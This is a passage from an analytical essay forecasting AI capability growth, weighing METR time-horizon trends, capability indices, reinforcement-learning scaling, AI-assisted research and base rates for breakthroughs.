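The paper's text doesn't give a number for either ceiling, but we can work out upper limits. The single S-curve was at half its ceiling in June 2025, and GPT-5 scored 138 minutes two months later, so the ceiling should be below about 4.6 hours. The two-part model matches METR's exponential until mid-2026, so we can start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes and double every 196 days, which gives about 5.5 hours at reasoning's turning point. After that, reasoning and the base can each at most double the horizon, so the ceiling is below about 22 hours. GPT-5's horizon was 1.55 times as long on METR's newer set of tasks,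 which would raise the two limits to about 7 and 34 hours.

On the newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate is well above the first ceiling and about twice the 5.5 hours that both the two-part model and METR's old trend implied for that month. The bottom of the interval fits either forecast. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR would hardly have needed that warning for a model with a 7-hour horizon, so the single S-curve has almost certainly failed.

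The two-part model is harder to test, because its plateau could lie above the level at which METR's measurements stop being reliable. The measurements also depend increasingly on how they are analyzed. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human working times. It estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10 percent. A slowdown in growth would therefore be better evidence for the two-part model than any single horizon below its plateau.

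Capability indices can still measure models with time horizons beyond 16 hours. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled about four times a year while reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, or 3.4 points per doubling. The AECI rises about 1.4 times as fast as the ECI, so each doubling corresponds to just under 5 AECI points. Under the two-part model, the horizon can double at most twice more after June 2026, which corresponds to about 10 AECI points. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points between June and the autumn, and by November an unreleased model was 16.4 points above the June model. That larger gain is evidence against the plateau, although the conversion is rough, the index is Anthropic's own, and nobody knows whether the old relation between index and horizon still holds.

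### A one-time advance or a steady supply

A milder version of the same idea predicts no ceiling. On this view, companies got a burst of progress by scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, but they could not repeat it once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their compute. Growth then returns to the older rate from a higher level. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years instead of every 7 months, it ends up about 11 times as long as it would have been. Every later milestone then arrives two years earlier than on the old trend.

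The two views give quite different dates for reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. The horizon would reach a working month in late 2028 if it doubled every 7 months, or in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.5 months.

The best argument for a one-time advance is the cost of scaling reinforcement learning, which stopped being negligible in 2025. Time horizons also briefly seemed to support this view, since the best OpenAI model's horizon rose only from 138 to 162 minutes between August and November 2025. The apparent slowdown ended days later with the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

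The tasks may also have exaggerated the burst. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so some of the acceleration in 2024 may have come from the tasks. The horizon should then have grown more slowly beyond 30 minutes, but it kept growing fast, which makes the progress of 2025 look more impressive.

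The predicted return to the old rate had not appeared on Epoch AI's index by late 2026. This doesn't refute the claim about reinforcement learning, because that year's faster pretraining gains could have replaced it as the source of growth. If so, there were two temporary advances in a row, and anyone who extended the fast trend was right because the second advance came soon enough to sustain it. Defenders of long trends expect progress to work this way, although the second advance came from an old stage of training that OpenAI may have neglected.

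#### Whether AI will find the next methods

New methods could also arrive faster if AI does more of the research. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. As Mowshowitz stresses, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

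Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks the first link has proved much stronger than he expected. The second may still weaken, because experiments need computing power and some improvements might appear only in larger training runs. A doubling of the pace of progress without a shortage of compute is evidence that compute does not tightly limit research today, though it could later.

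Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to the third link, because reinforcement learning let the same effort produce more progress. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up must attribute more of it to this link. The cause matters for forecasting the next method, because easy gains from reinforcement learning can run out, while AI systems that helped with research on one method could help find another.

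Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how far benchmark trends apply to real research. Naam compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed gap of 33 times would only delay real-world progress, by about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days. A widening gap would weaken the case for accelerating research more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. This finding covers only four months at one company, but the internal tasks are closer than benchmark tasks to the work that would have to speed up.

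### Adding unknown methods to a forecast

A forecaster can include methods that nobody has invented yet, without knowing what they will be, by assuming how often they arrive and how large their effects are. If methods arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that at least one arrives within T years is 1 − e^(−λT).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tentatively suggested a chance of about 8 percent a year for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, as developers scaled it up and refined it. His examples included models that learn continually while in use and models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. With λ = 0.08, the chance of such a breakthrough within five years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. For superhuman programmers to arrive this way within five years, the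 breakthrough has to come in the first three or four, which lowers the chance to between 21 and 27 percent.

The result depends heavily on the annual rate, which is little more than a guess. A rate of 4 percent gives an 18 percent chance over five years, and a rate of 16 percent gives a 55 percent chance. If AI assistance raised the rate by half every year, from 8 percent to about 40 percent in the fifth year, the chance would be 65 percent. People who are confident in one view of AI research should therefore choose a very different rate from people who are confident in the other.

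#### A base rate from other technologies

Historical data seem to give a less subjective rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, most of them technological, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. She measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, clearly produced jumps of more than a century. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and about 1.4 percent of new records were such jumps.

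These two averages give very different forecasts for AI. One jump per thousand years implies a 0.5 percent chance of a jump in five years. But models set about four new ECI records a year, so five years would bring about 20, and a 1.4 percent chance of a jump at each record implies about a 25 percent chance overall. Many of the trends in the survey went decades or centuries between records, and the survey doesn't establish whether years or records are the right unit for a field that moves this quickly.

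The survey's jump sizes are even harder to apply to AI. A century of progress in a slow trend can be a modest improvement, but a century at the ECI's earlier rate of 6 points a year would be 600 points, compared with a total rise of about 36 from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The arrival of reasoning models was worth about nine months of progress on this index, too little to count even among the survey's smaller jumps, which start at ten years. AI Impacts also picked many of its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its rates are too high for technology in general. The survey is good evidence that huge jumps are rare, but it gives no rate for jumps as small as the one from reasoning models, which was still large enough to ruin a forecast.

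#### How much a method adds

A forecast also needs the effect of each method. Suppose the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year and new methods arrive once every five years on average, a rate invented for this example. Suppose also that each method has the effect Epoch AI found for reasoning models, a jump of 4.7 points and a slope steeper by 8 points a year. A method that arrives during a five-year period does so halfway through on average, so by the end it adds an average of 4.7 points from the jump and 20 from the steeper slope.

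| New methods in five years | Chance | Average rise in the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 70 points |
| One | 37% | 95 points |
| Two | 18% | 119 points |
| Three or more | 8% | 144 points or more |

The long-run doubling time of seven months already includes the effect of several past methods, so a forecaster who adds future methods to it must first remove that effect to avoid double counting. The rate of 14 points a year comes only from reasoning models and includes fewer past methods. If those gains prove temporary and the rate falls back to 6 points a year, the rise without a new method is 30 points instead of 70. That difference is larger than the effect of one new method, so the forecast depends at least as much on whether the current methods keep working as on when the next one arrives.
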